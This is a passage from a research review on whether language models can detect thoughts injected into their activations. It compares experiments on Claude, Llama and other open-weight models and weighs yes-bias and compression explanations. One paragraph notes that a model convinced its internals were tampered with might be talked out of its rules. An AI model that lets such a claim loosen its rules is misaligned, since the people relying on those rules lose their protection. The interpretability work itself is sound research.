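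The model says "yes" before it names the concept, but Lindsey's earlier research found that models plan ahead, so a "yes" could be the first step toward a sentence about tomatoes. Shiller finds support for this in the high-strength answers. With "poetry", Opus 4.1 wrote "I find myself drawn to poetry" rather than a string of words about poems. That sentence also leads up to the concept, though more clumsily than the successful reports do.

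If this impulse explained the detections, most of them should have disappeared with the alternative prompt, which let the model mention tomatoes after its usual "no". Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 9 of 50 trials (18%), and its answers resembled the earlier ones. Fifty trials are too few to reveal a small decline (the 95% interval is about 10% to 31%), but they are good evidence that the impulse isn't the whole explanation.

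Shiller accepts that this result counts against the proposal but remains unconvinced by Lindsey's. Adding a vector can disrupt a model's existing inclinations in many ways, any of which might turn a denial into a claim. Shiller also notes that a model that never reports tampering when there is none may have a general resistance to reporting it. Developers would have a reason to train in this resistance, because a model that believes someone has altered its internals may be easier to talk out of its rules. In that case, the absence of false positives would partly reflect the resistance, and an injection could produce a "yes" by weakening it.

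Shiller also has general reasons to doubt that language models introspect. Most of their training consists of predicting text by other writers, and observing their own activations would help little with that. Even a model that could introspect might not connect its activations with the "I" of the assistant, any more than with the "I" of a Reddit user whose next comment it is predicting. Lindsey makes the related point that the models never encountered an injection during training, so whatever detects one must have developed for another purpose.

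These arguments make introspection less likely at the outset but don't explain the pattern of results. The base models' poor scores partly answer the point about "I". Assistant training, unlike most pretraining, gives a model one character to play consistently. That training could link the character's reports to the network's internal states, or it could just instill the firm "no".

### Random and negated vectors

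Random vectors worked less well than concept vectors of the same length, which suggests that Opus 4.1 was not reacting to just any disturbance of a given size. Random vectors produced no detections until Lindsey made them as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength at which concept vectors already worked. Even then, the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. Those 9 trials required only detection, since a random vector represents no concept to name, whereas the 20% rate for concept vectors also required naming the concept. The difference in detection may therefore be larger than the difference between the two rates.

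Length alone, then, does not determine detection. But vectors of equal length do not affect the model equally. In a space with 5,000 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine of only about 0.01 with any particular direction that the later layers use, so it may have little effect on them, whereas a concept vector lies along directions they use. To show that a vector's meaning affects detection, and not just the amount of disruption, an experimenter would have to match the vectors by their effect on neutral text.

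The nine detections are unlikely to be chance, since there were none in 100 trials without an injection. The model could not have recognized a concept in a random vector, so it either registered something unusual that had no content or became less likely to say "no".

Lindsey also found that subtracting concept vectors at strength 4 worked about as well for detection as adding them. Subtracting the vector for bread should make a model less likely to mention bread, so a greater tendency to mention bread can't explain these reports, though the reversed vector might represent some other concept in the model. With both random and reversed vectors, the words the model claimed to notice followed no clear pattern and included "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania". Lindsey suspects the model made up the concepts it named but thinks the detections may still be genuine.

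If adding a vector raises the score for "yes" in proportion to its strength, subtracting it should lower that score. The similar detection rates for added and reversed vectors look more like a response to the size of the disturbance, which could be anomaly detection or a weakening of the "no". But the totals could also be similar because some concepts might favor "yes" when added and others when subtracted. Comparing the two directions concept by concept would show whether the same vectors lead to detection in both.

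Lindsey suggests a mechanism that becomes active when activations differ from what would be expected in the context. Since Opus 4.1 detects some concepts better than others, the mechanism may respond only to certain directions. Lindsey does not try to establish how detection works and acknowledges that the process could be shallow and narrowly specialized.

### Asking about "anything unusual"

All the detection results so far came from prompts that described thought injection. Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment. The model answered "yes" 20% of the time without an injection, and in 42% of 50 trials with an injection at the best layer and strength 2. Only two of those 50 responses suggested awareness of the injected concept. When the concept was "amphitheaters", the model described "architectural spaces layered within my processing",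 and when it was "memories", the model described different textures of remembering.

Lindsey takes this as a sign that explaining the setup helps the model detect injections. The remaining "yes" answers might mean that the model detected the injection without identifying the concept. But the injection may also have made "yes" more likely on a question to which the model had no firm answer. An unrelated question that the model normally answers "yes" 20% of the time would have helped to separate these explanations, but none of the 20 control questions was chosen for that purpose.

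The increase gives a rough estimate of how each kind of score shift would affect other questions. Going from 20% to 42% changes the yes–no logit difference from about −1.4 to −0.3. If the injection adds a fixed amount of about 1.1, a question that normally gets 1% "yes" would rise to only about 3%, which is far too little to explain the detection rate. If the injection instead shrinks the difference to just under a quarter of its size, the same question would rise to about 26%, which is more than enough.

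Compression would also have to leave the unrelated questions looking unaffected, which it could do if the model answered them very firmly. For example, a logit difference of −15 would shrink to about −3.5, which still gives only 3% "yes". This calculation assumes that all vectors have the same effect, but a few vectors with large effects could produce the same totals. It therefore shows only that compression is compatible with these answer rates, not that it occurred in Opus 4.1.

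Lindsey also asked the models "What are you thinking about?" and "What's going on in your mind?" while injecting a concept on every token. Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 named the concept more often than other models. Lindsey acknowledges that an impulse to talk about the concept could produce these answers.

### A later test on Claude Sonnet 4.5

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which includes an injection experiment on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for the parts of a model's activations that it can put into words. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated a direction that tends to make the model produce that token, immediately or later in the text. They averaged over 1,000 varied texts so that the direction would not depend on one context.

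The researchers then used a version of the injected-thoughts prompt in which they wrote the beginning of the answer, including the claim to have detected a thought, so Sonnet 4.5 only had to name the thought. Without an injection, its most likely answer was "elephant", which was also one of the most common false alarms from the helpful-only version of Opus 4. When they injected one of their directions during the user's message, Sonnet 4.5 named the right concept in most trials. Injecting "lightning" did not make it say "lightning" earlier in the answer.

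A model can therefore name an injected concept even when no vector is acting on its answer and it is not generally more likely to say the word. The experiment can't show whether Sonnet 4.5 would have detected the injection, because the researchers supplied the "yes". It also doesn't change the rate of about 20% that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites for Opus 4 and 4.1.

Gurnee and colleagues also built concept vectors with Lindsey's recipe and split each into a part made from their word directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, or about a quarter of its length. Yet injecting it led to correct names nearly as often as injecting the pure word directions, while the remainder led to few even at several times the strength. If the vectors in Opus 4.1 divide in the same way, most of each injection did little to help the model name the concept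 but could still have disturbed its other computations. Injecting the two parts separately, without supplying the "yes", would show which one makes a model report an injection.

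## Llama 3.1 8B: answering yes or no compared with locating the injection

Lindsey's control counted Claude's answers to unrelated questions, but answers can stay the same while the model's scores for the possible answers change. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured those scores in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose public weights let anyone read them. Early injections moved the model toward "yes" as much on questions such as whether the Earth is flat as on the detection question. But when asked which of ten sentences contained the injection, the same model was right up to 88% of the time.

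### The detection question

In each trial, Llama read one short sentence, such as "The door opens slowly", and a message from a researcher who might inject a thought there. Hahami and colleagues added a concept vector only at the tokens of that sentence. They then asked whether the model had detected an injected thought, told it to answer YES or NO, and measured the yes–no logit difference. The vector could therefore affect the result only through attention to earlier tokens.

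The experiment covered ten concepts, from dust and trumpets to betrayal and recursion, at eight layers and five injection strengths. Every vector had length 1 before it was multiplied by the injection strength, so the strength equals the length of the added vector.

Without an injection, the difference averaged −3.96, or a probability of about 2% for YES. With a baseline this low, the model will nearly always answer NO, so the researchers subtracted the baseline from each result and counted anything above zero as a detection. By this measure, accuracy at layer 0 and strength 5 was 97.3%, compared with 50% by chance.

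The average shift at that setting was +3.19, which leaves the raw difference at −3.96 + 3.19 = −0.77. The probability of YES has risen to about 32%, but NO is still the more likely answer on an average trial. Adjusted accuracy therefore measures how often an injection makes the model less sure of its "no" than usual, not how often the model reports an injection, so it could be high even if the model always answered NO.

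A less firm "no" could still be evidence of detection if it occurred only when the question was about injected thoughts.

### The same injections with factual questions

To check this, Hahami and colleagues kept the same injections but replaced the detection question with factual ones whose answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At layer 0 and strength 5, the yes–no difference on these questions rose by 3.22, slightly more than on the detection question. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the detection shift minus the factual shift averaged −0.01, with a spread of 0.03.

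The two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, which *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) reports again. The correlation is the weaker of the two results, because it would have been perfect even if the detection question had always shifted exactly twice as far as the factual ones. The difference of −0.01 rules out that possibility, in which half of each shift on the detection question would have been specific to that question.

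| Layer | Adjusted accuracy at strength 5 | Mean shift, detection question | Mean shift, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.3% | +1.65 | +1.66 |
| 4 | 70.1% | +0.49 | +0.50 |
| 8 | 59.0% | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| 16 | 51.3% | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 49.8% | −0.41 | −0.39 |

The shifts in the table are averages over strengths 1 to 5. From layer 8 onward, the average shift was slightly toward NO, so Hahami and colleagues' description of the side effect as a push toward YES on any question fits only the early layers. The shift stayed close to −0.4 from layer 16 to layer 30, although an injection at layer 30 has almost no layers left in which to act. Part of that −0.4 may therefore come from how the researchers measured the baseline rather than from the injections. The two kinds of question still shifted together in those layers.

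The early shifts could come from a yes-bias or from compression toward zero. Controls with only "no" answers can't distinguish the two. Compression would shift the detection and factual questions equally only if the model's initial "no" was about equally firm on both. A yes-bias would shift them equally from any starting point, so it is the simpler explanation.

Lindsey's control could have missed a shift of this size. If the factual questions started near −4, as the detection question did, adding 3.22 would raise them only to about −0.8, which is still a "no". Hahami and colleagues leave open whether Claude differs from Llama because it is larger or because the control was less strict.

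The yes/no test provides no evidence that Llama detects injections, but the model might still have information about them that doesn't affect its yes/no answer.

### Asking where instead of whether

Godet, who had attributed apparent detection in small models to noise, proposed a way around the problem. Researchers could ask the model for a fact about the injection that is unrelated to its content, such as whether it is near the beginning or the end of the prompt, rather than whether there is an injection. Steering disturbs the model wherever the injection is, so a general disturbance wouldn't favor the right answer.

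Godet (2025), in *Introspection via localization*, then ran such an experiment. The model saw five numbered sentences, and Godet applied the vector to every token of one of them. Godet also wrote the start of the model's answer, "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE", so the model only had to supply the number. Each trial injected the same concept into each of the five sentences in turn, so a model that always chose sentence 2 would be right one time in five.

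Hahami and colleagues used the same prompt and opening with ten sentences, so chance is 10%. They took the number with the highest score as the model's answer. The invented scores below, for three sentences with the vector in sentence 3, show why a general side effect doesn't help the model locate the injection.

| Answer | No injection | Every score raised by 3 | Every score shrunk to a quarter | Only sentence 3 raised by 3 |
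|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 0.65 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 0.35 | 4.4 |
| Highest | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Raising or shrinking all the scores equally leaves sentence 2 with the highest score. Only a change that depends on where the vector is injected can make the model choose sentence 3. A bias toward "yes" doesn't matter either, because "yes" is not among the possible answers. The design also makes a coherence filter unnecessary, because a badly disrupted model would choose wrongly and lower its accuracy.

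However, the researchers have already written the "yes", so the test can't show whether the model would have reported an injection unprompted, and a model with no injection would still have to name a sentence. Forced choice is also easier, because the correct number needs only a small lead over the others, whereas a "yes" in the earlier test had to overcome a deficit of almost 4 logits.

### Accuracy by layer, strength and model size

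Llama did best with moderate-strength injections in early layers. Hahami and colleagues found 88% accuracy at layer 2 and 76% at layer 3, both at strength 5, and 65% at layer 4 and strength 8. Beyond layer 8, accuracy fell to chance. These are the best results from a grid of 77 settings, but with 500 predictions for each concept and setting, luck can't explain 88%. Typical scores are far lower. In a similar sweep, Hahami, Sinha and Jain reached 100% at the best setting but averaged only 16.8% over all layers and strengths.

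*Introspection via localization* also reports better results with early layers in Gemma 3 27B, which chose correctly in 98% of 50 predictions when the vector entered at the 18th of its 62 layers. Claude, however, detected injections best when they were made about two-thirds of the way through its layers. The models may differ, or locating an injection and reporting one may depend on different processes.

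Godet also compared many open-weight models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, using five sentences, 500 predictions per model and an injection a quarter of the way up the layers. Models began to do better than chance at around 1 billion parameters, and accuracy improved steadily with size. However, every model received the same injection strength of 10, which may have suited some models better than others and could explain part of the trend.

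When Godet increased the injection strength in a given model, accuracy rose from chance to a peak and then fell. Lindsey found the same pattern in Claude's reports, but a yes-bias can't have caused the rise here.

The advantage of early layers also comes partly from the size of the injected vector relative to the residual stream. Each layer adds to the stream, so its norm usually grows in later layers, and a vector of fixed norm becomes a smaller part of it. Llama's best injection strength rose from 5 at layer 2 to 8 at layer 4, which is consistent with later injections needing to be stronger to have the same effect.

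*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) removed this difference by setting each injection to a fixed multiple of the typical activation length at its layer. The test used nine sentences and the model OLMo 3 32B. With vectors four times the typical length, OLMo found the right sentence 89.6% of the time after injections at layer 0 but only 37.7% after injections at layer 6. Depth therefore affects accuracy even when the relative dose is the same, at least in this model.

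### Comparing two injections

Hahami and colleagues also injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked Llama which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths and asked again. Only the positions of the two strengths change between the halves of the trial, so a general push toward either answer cancels out. To remove Llama's preference for one number over the other, they subtracted the difference between the two scores measured without an injection.

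Llama chose correctly 83% of the time with strengths 3 and 7 at layer 3, and 73% of the time with strengths 2 and 6 at the same layer, where chance is 50%. Its accuracy averaged 47% over layers 15 to 30.

The researchers take the higher accuracy with larger gaps as a sign that Llama is sensitive to degrees of strength. But the gap is 4 in both examples, and the ratio is larger for 2 and 6, the pair with lower accuracy. Accuracy may differ because an injection of strength 7 stands out more than one of strength 6. If so, Llama may be picking the sentence that stands out more rather than comparing two magnitudes.

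This experiment replaced an earlier, weaker one. The first version of the paper, posted in December 2025 as *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, followed Lindsey's procedure more closely. It reported that Llama named the injected concept about 20% of the time, the same rate as Claude Opus 4.1, but did far worse when the question took other forms, such as multiple choice. It also reported that Llama could classify an injection's strength as weak, moderate, strong or very strong with up to 70% accuracy, where chance is 25%.

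Side effects could have contributed to both positive results. A concept vector makes its own word more likely, which is why the second version, from March 2026, does not use naming as evidence. In the classification task, the vector could affect the answer directly, so a stronger injection might favor a different label without the model judging its strength. The baseline was also easier to beat than it looks. The old experimental settings, which remain in the second version's appendix, list only the strengths 4, 9 and 16, so a model that always answered "moderate" would have been right a third of the time.

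The two versions therefore use "partial introspection" for different findings. The first uses it mainly for rating the strength of one injection, and the second for comparing injections or locating one among several sentences, which a uniform side effect can't explain.

### How the location reaches the answer

At the end of the prompt, the model chooses the number, but the vector was injected into a much earlier sentence, so attention has to carry some trace of it forward. Hahami and colleagues found that attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer, respond to injections at every depth, including depths where Llama's answers are no better than chance. They also found that the disturbance shrinks as later layers process it. Their explanation is that an early injection leaves enough layers for attention to move the signal and for the middle layers to turn it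 into a choice, while a late injection comes after those steps are finished.

The shrinking can't explain this by itself, since a late injection has fewer layers in which to shrink. The missed computation must explain most of it.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide more specific evidence in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, which tested Llama 3.1 8B and two other models. They injected a concept at one of ten labeled tokens rather than across a whole sentence, and let the model answer "none". To find the parts responsible, they took a run with an injection and replaced the output of one attention head at the end of the prompt with its output from a run without an injection. For most heads this made almost no difference. In Llama, replacing the output of a single head in layer 17 reduced accuracy the most.

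After an injection, that head attended more to the token just after the altered one. When Zou and colleagues redirected its attention to another candidate, that candidate became the model's most frequent answer. They call the head a router head because it helps select which position the model reports. A separate group of 32 heads in layers 13 to 16 influences whether the model names a position or answers "none".

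If the sentence task relies on the same head, an injection above layer 17 would come too late for the head to use it. But Hahami and colleagues saw accuracy fall to chance after layer 8. Either other necessary steps take place between layers 8 and 17, or the fixed-length vectors they injected were already too small after layer 8 for the model to use.

### Finding a conspicuous sentence

*Introspection via localization* states, "There is no way to fake high accuracy on this task." High accuracy on many trials rules out luck, and the design rules out a uniform shift in scores as the explanation. The model also can't get the answer by reading its own odd output, because the number is the first thing it writes. But ruling these out doesn't show that the model recognizes a thought as injected.

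The injection may simply make one sentence more conspicuous. Attention uses softmax to turn query-key match scores into weights, so a small change in a score can greatly change the weight. Suppose a head attends equally to ten sentences and an injection raises one sentence's score by 3. That sentence's weight grows about 20-fold before normalization, and its share of attention rises from 10% to 69%. If the head also passes on the sentence's number, the model will tend to answer correctly. Llama's router head works roughly this way. A stronger injection could draw still more attention, so the strength comparison doesn't exclude this explanation either.

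Even an untrained network can carry a trace of the injection's location. Rubin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations from outside, to identify the altered sentence. After OLMo had trained on 8.4 billion tokens of text, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were still at chance, 11.1%. Before any training, when the network's weights were random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. In a separate test on three random networks with no question in the prompt, strong injections left a trace that a probe could still use 256 tokens after the list ended.

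A random network has no concept of a thought or of itself, but it still carries the trace because attention spreads any large change to later positions. Training then taught OLMo to use this kind of information to answer a question, which the random network couldn't do. But Rubin and colleagues point out that the probe's success does not show that the model relies on the same trace the probe uses.

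OLMo reached its 89.6% without any assistant training, whereas none of Lindsey's base models scored above zero on detection. This fits Godet's suggestion that small models can register an injection but tend not to report it. It fits equally well with the simpler explanation that a forced choice needs less evidence than a voluntary report.

When Godet asked "Which sentence do you prefer?" with the same injections, the model chose the steered sentence no more often than chance, so the vector does not make the model give that sentence's number in answer to every question. But a reader who repeated the experiment found that asking which sentence was most abstract located the injection at least as well as asking about an injected thought. The vectors came from pairs of specific and general words, such as "dog" and "animal", so they may have made the sentence seem more abstract. Godet took the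 reader's result as confirmation of introspection, arguing that a model would naturally perceive an injected thought as abstract or as standing out. The result is at least as compatible with the model detecting something about the sentence without detecting that its activations were altered.

A vector's length isn't always enough for a model to locate the injection. When Zou and colleagues replaced their concept vectors with random ones of the same length, accuracy fell below the 10% expected from guessing. This comparison favors concept vectors somewhat, because the researchers had kept the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials. Models can locate random vectors under other conditions. Rubin and colleagues used equal numbers of concept and random vectors, and OLMo was right 89.6% of the time overall, so it must have located at least 79% of the random ones even if it located every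 concept vector. Their vectors were four times as long as a typical activation and covered a whole sentence, and the model could not answer "none". Evidently, a model can locate a random vector that is large enough, but a smaller vector may have to lie along directions that the attention heads use.

Zou and colleagues also put the concept's word at one of the ten positions, without an injection, and models rarely chose it. Llama's correct answers therefore do not come from treating the injection as an out-of-place word. The task still does not show whether Llama detects a concept or only an unusual activation, because Llama never has to name the concept.

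The task also measured false positives, because "none" was a possible answer, and Llama's false positive rate varied widely with the labels. With the digits 0 to 9 in order, Llama located 71.6% of injections and correctly answered "none" on 70% of trials without an injection. With the digits in random order, it located 35.7% of injections, still more than three times chance, but named a position on about 87% of trials without an injection.

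## Fourteen open-weight models: weakened answers and mismatched concepts

Llama 3.1 8B is one small model, and others might not share its side effect. *Introspection or entropy?*, online by late June 2026, looked for the effect in 14 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, some as small as Gemma-1B and as large as Qwen-235B. Its author, Agastya Sridharan, studies computer science and philosophy at Harvard and posts as agastya. Sridharan concludes that an injection produces the "yes" by weakening whatever answer the model would have given, and that the vector then supplies the concept's name. The data support the claim about weakened answers better than the claim about the concept's name.

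Sridharan built vectors for 50 nouns and injected each one at seven depths, from about 14% of the way up the layers to the top, and at five strengths from 3.5 to 6, for a total of 1,750 different injections per model. All the models received the same strengths, but a given strength is not the same dose in every model. The blog post *Same size, different mind* at first found no detection in any model, including one in which other researchers had reported it, because the dose was wrong.

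### The introspection score

After the usual explanation about injected thoughts, each model had to answer YES or NO to a detection question or to a factual question such as "Is the Earth flat?" Sridharan measured the yes–no logit difference, Δ, with and without the injection, and defined an introspection score:

score = (Δ_injected − Δ_normal) on the detection question − (Δ_injected − Δ_normal) on the factual questions

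Suppose an injection moves the difference from −4 to −1 on the detection question and from −8 to −6 on the factual ones. The shifts are 3 and 2, so the score is +1. The design follows *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), the earlier study of Llama 3.1 8B.

The score averaged +0.013 across all 14 models (95% confidence interval −0.138 to +0.163). But Qwen-1.7B scored +4.14 and Llama-3B +3.27, while OLMo-7B scored −2.79 and Qwen-32B −2.83. Sridharan calls the result deflationary because the average is near zero, and mixed because individual models show large effects.

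The average only weakly supports a deflationary reading, because even if a few models could detect injections, negative scores in other models could cancel out their positive scores. The interval is also too narrow to support a claim about open models in general. If each model counted as one observation, the four extreme scores alone would widen the interval to at least 1 logit on either side of the average. Counting all 700 combinations of model and concept as independent would produce an interval as narrow as Sridharan's, but the results for the 50 concepts in one model all reflect that model's peculiarities.

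The variation in scores is better evidence that something other than introspection produces at least some of them. A model with 1.7 billion parameters got the highest score and a much larger one from the same family got the lowest, which would be strange if the score measured an ability that improves with size. Raising the injection strength from 3.5 to 6 also lowered Qwen-32B's score from −2.09 to −3.56.

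### Compression toward zero

Godet had already suggested a possible explanation in *Introspection or confusion?*. Godet asked Mistral Small, a 22-billion-parameter model, whether it detected an injected thought and whether it believed that 1+1=3. As steering grew stronger, the yes–no difference rose on both questions. Godet's explanation is that the difference averages about zero over arbitrary states of the network, so when it starts out very negative, almost any large disturbance will bring it closer to zero. Strong steering should therefore have this effect whatever the question is. Theia Vogel, first author on *Latent Introspection*, describes an extreme case in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. At strength 500, instead of the usual 20, the model answered "yes" half the time to both the detection question and the control questions, which corresponds to a difference of zero.

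A simplified example shows how this can happen. Most models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before computing logits. Suppose an injection adds a component that is as long as the original stream, at right angles to it, and favors neither answer. The combined stream is about 1.41 times as long, so rescaling shrinks the original part by that factor. A yes–no logit difference of −4 then becomes about −2.8. Real injections also pass through other layers, and Sridharan did not establish which mechanism is responsible. The study lists off-distribution activations as one candidate. Another is that boosting words related to the concept disrupts the scores of unrelated answers.

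One formula covers both compression and a yes-bias:

Δ_injected = kΔ_normal + c

A pure yes-bias has k = 1 and a positive c. Pure compression has c = 0 and k between 0 and 1, so firmer answers shift further. Sridharan plotted each question's normal difference against its average shift and found that the questions with the firmest "no" moved furthest toward "yes", as expected under compression but not under a yes-bias.

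Compression can also push the introspection score above or below zero without any introspection. If k is the same for all questions, the score is (1 − k) × (normal factual difference − normal detection difference). A model will therefore get a positive score if it normally denies injections more firmly than it denies that the Earth is flat, and a negative score if it denies them less firmly.

Qwen-32B's results closely fit the compression explanation. Its normal difference was −2.4 on the detection question and −8.9 on the factual questions. Injections moved the factual answers by 3.55 on average, shrinking that difference by about 40%. The same shrinkage would move the detection answer by 0.96 and give a score of about −2.6. Sridharan measured a detection shift of 0.72 and a score of −2.83. Unequal starting points can therefore explain nearly all of the model's negative score. The large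 positive scores of Qwen-1.7B and Llama-3B need the same check. If the detection question shifts further in those models than factual questions with an equally firm "no", compression alone can't explain the larger shift.

### The same shift as a logit and as a probability

Answer counts can hide all of this, because a given change in logits has very different effects on probability depending on where it starts. Here an injection adds 3 to the yes–no difference on three questions:

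| Difference before | Difference after | Probability of "yes" before | Probability of "yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −7 | 0.005% | 0.09% |
| −4 | −1 | 1.8% | 27% |
| −1.5 | +1.5 | 18% | 82% |

In every row, the odds of "yes" rise about 20-fold. A researcher who collected 100 answers to each question would probably see no "yes" to the top question, before or after the injection. For the bottom question, the count would rise from about 18 to about 82. Judging by these counts alone, the researcher would conclude that the injection was harmless for the top question and powerful for the bottom one, although it had the same effect on the logits in both cases.

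Controls that count spoken answers, like Lindsey's, are therefore least sensitive when the questions are obvious. In Qwen-14B, the normal yes–no difference was about −25 on both kinds of question, so even if steering added 10, the answer would still be "no". Godet saw a misleading result of this kind in Mistral Small. At a steering strength of about 6, the model said "yes" to the detection question and "no" to 1+1=3, which looks like selective detection, but the yes–no difference was rising on both.

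Reporting probabilities instead of answers doesn't solve the problem. In *qwen introspection*, Vogel's blog post about Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, injecting "cat" raised the probability of "yes" from 0.150% to 0.522%. That is a shift of about 1.25 logits, which would raise a probability of 50% to 78%, though the change looks negligible when the starting probability is this low. A control question with an even lower starting probability could shift by the same number of logits and appear not to move.

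For this reason, Mikolaj Hasik repeated Godet's comparison in logits, using concept vectors in Gemma 2 9B and 27B. For some concepts, such as "water", the detection and control questions shifted together. For others, such as "sandwich", the detection question moved toward "yes" at strengths that left the control unchanged. When Hasik injected "logic" into the 27B model at strength 2, the detection question moved toward "yes" while the control fell below its normal value, making its "no" firmer, which neither compression nor a yes-bias would do. Hasik shows individual examples without a systematic count, so it is unclear how common such results are, but they are evidence against Godet's conclusion that detection in small models is purely noise.

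A graded measure can also show a change when the model's stated answer never varies. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered activations in eight open-weight models and asked whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer on every scorable trial, but it reported lower confidence on altered trials. Its confidence separated altered from unaltered trials with an AUROC of 0.647, which is the probability of ranking a random altered trial and a random unaltered one in the right order (chance is 0.5). Lower confidence could be a faint sign of detection, but compression would also produce it.

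Ferrara proposes separating the two by comparing each intervention with a random one that disrupts the model's output equally, rather than one of equal length. If both interventions weakened the model's answers to the same degree, a remaining difference in its reports would be harder to attribute to compression. Ferrara achieved this match in only one of the eight models.

### Reversing the questions

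Sridharan's inversion test uses questions whose normal answer is "yes". "Is the Earth flat?" becomes "Is the Earth round?", and the detection question becomes "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" The table gives the shift each explanation predicts, assuming an unsteered model correctly says "yes" to both reversed questions.

| Explanation | Earth flat? | Earth round? | Injected thought? | Control trial? |
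|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-bias | Toward yes | Toward yes | Toward yes | Toward yes |
| Compression | Toward yes | Toward no | Toward yes | Toward no |
| Detection without side effects | No shift | No shift | Toward yes | Toward no |

Only the factual questions can distinguish detection from compression here, since both predict the same shifts on the other two.

In Qwen-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-235B, injections moved answers toward "no" even on questions where the answer is obviously "yes", so a yes-bias can't be the whole explanation in those models. Qwen-235B's answers to the control-trial question also moved toward "no". That shift would have looked like introspection if Sridharan had not also asked about the Earth.

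Other models followed different patterns. Gemma-1B moved toward "yes" on both reversed questions, as a yes-bias predicts. Qwen-14B moved toward "no" on the factual questions but strongly toward "yes" on the control-trial question, so injecting a thought made it more likely to answer that none had been injected. Mistral-123B moved toward "yes" on the factual questions and toward "no" on the control-trial question.

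Sridharan treats Mistral-123B as one of the irregular cases, but it meets the study's own standard for introspection, a larger shift toward "no" on the control-trial question than on the factual questions. One such model among 14 is weak evidence, especially since its factual answers also shifted, but it would be a good model to test again.

Part of the confusion probably comes from the awkward wording of the control-trial question, which an unsteered model may not answer with a firm "yes". If Qwen-14B normally leaned toward "no", compression would explain its shift toward "yes". When Sridharan plotted the shifts against each question's normal yes–no difference instead of averaging them by model, most of the irregularities disappeared, and large differences of either sign shrank toward zero.

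Results from the largest models fit compression less well. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, asked steered models 20 questions whose correct answer is "no". Without steering, Qwen3-235B wrongly said "yes" to two of them, including whether household fires can destroy diamonds. With steering, it said "yes" to these only 54.0% and 51.5% of the time, close to the even split that complete compression would produce. Llama 3.1 405B also got the diamonds question wrong without steering, but with steering it said "yes" only 30.1% of the time. Compression alone can't reduce a "yes" below 50%, so either something else also shifted the model toward "no" or many of its responses were neither "yes" nor "no".

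Compression should also have weakened the models' correct "no" answers. Using the logit lens, Lederman and Mahowald found instead that steering mostly made "no" more likely relative to "yes" on those questions. The general side effect in these two models may therefore include a push toward "no", which would make "yes" answers to the detection question harder to dismiss as a side effect.

### Injecting one concept and asking about another

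In the mismatch test, the prompt names a specific concept, such as "oceans", tells the model that the researcher may have injected a thought about it, and asks whether the model detected one. On matched trials, Sridharan injected the vector for the named concept. On mismatched trials, Sridharan injected the vector for one of the five concepts whose vectors were least similar in direction to the named concept's, such as "masquerades" for "oceans". The mismatch gap is the shift toward "yes" on matched trials minus the shift on mismatched trials.

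A model that recognized the injected concept should say "yes" more readily when that concept matched the question than when it didn't. None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant difference. For most models, the matched injection produced the larger shift for only about half of the 50 concepts, as expected by chance.

The study's cleanest comparison is between matched and mismatched trials. Both use the same question, so the model starts from the same yes–no difference. If steering compresses that difference equally in both, the effect cancels out. The comparison avoids the unequal starting points that distort the introspection score.

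The result is good evidence that recognizing the injected concept doesn't determine the "yes", but it doesn't rule out weaker or rarer forms of access to content. Sridharan averaged over 35 combinations of layer and strength, so a content-specific shift of 1 logit at only two of them would add 0.06 to the average gap. The question also contains the word "oceans", which may make an oceans vector less unusual in that prompt than a masquerades vector. If models respond to unusual activations, this would favor a "yes" to the mismatched injection and could offset some of the effect of recognizing content.

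A gap can also be real without being statistically significant. Ferrara handles this better by testing whether an effect is small enough to ignore. Pooled over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered trials, the models' reports had an AUROC of 0.5007, and the test bounded their advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. A similar bound on the mismatch gap would show how much access to content the models could have, given Sridharan's data.

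Content-agnostic detection, in which a model detects an unusual activation but not its content, remains possible. A person who felt that something was wrong but didn't know what might answer "yes" to a question about oceans, regardless of whether the cause was oceans or masquerades. A model with this kind of detection would show no mismatch gap, and neither would a model whose "no" had merely weakened.

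Sridharan also argues that the missing gap shows that the models fail two of Lindsey's criteria, metacognitive representation and internality, but neither conclusion follows. A model can meet the metacognitive criterion by representing only that a thought is unusual, which would not require a gap. Internality rules out influence through text the model has already written, and in this test the YES or NO is the first token of the answer.

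### How the model names the right concept

If the "yes" does not depend on the concept, correct naming needs a separate explanation. Sridharan attributes it to concept leakage, because the vector is still active when the model has to name a concept.

The mismatch test does not test this explanation, because it measures only the YES or NO answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* provides more direct evidence by starting the model's answer with "The thought is about" and letting the model continue. Stronger steering made models, including base models without assistant training, name the injected concept more often. At high strengths, however, models claimed detection less often. Leakage predicts this combination of better naming and worse detection.

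However, leakage does not always accompany a "yes". In *Same size, different mind*, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct reported an injection on 47% of trials but never named the concept, even though steering continued while it answered. The dose was large enough to change the answer but not to make the concept's name likely enough to appear. Because a "yes" and a correct name need different amounts of steering, a study that counts a success only when both occur may be measuring leakage at one dose and a weakened "no" at another.

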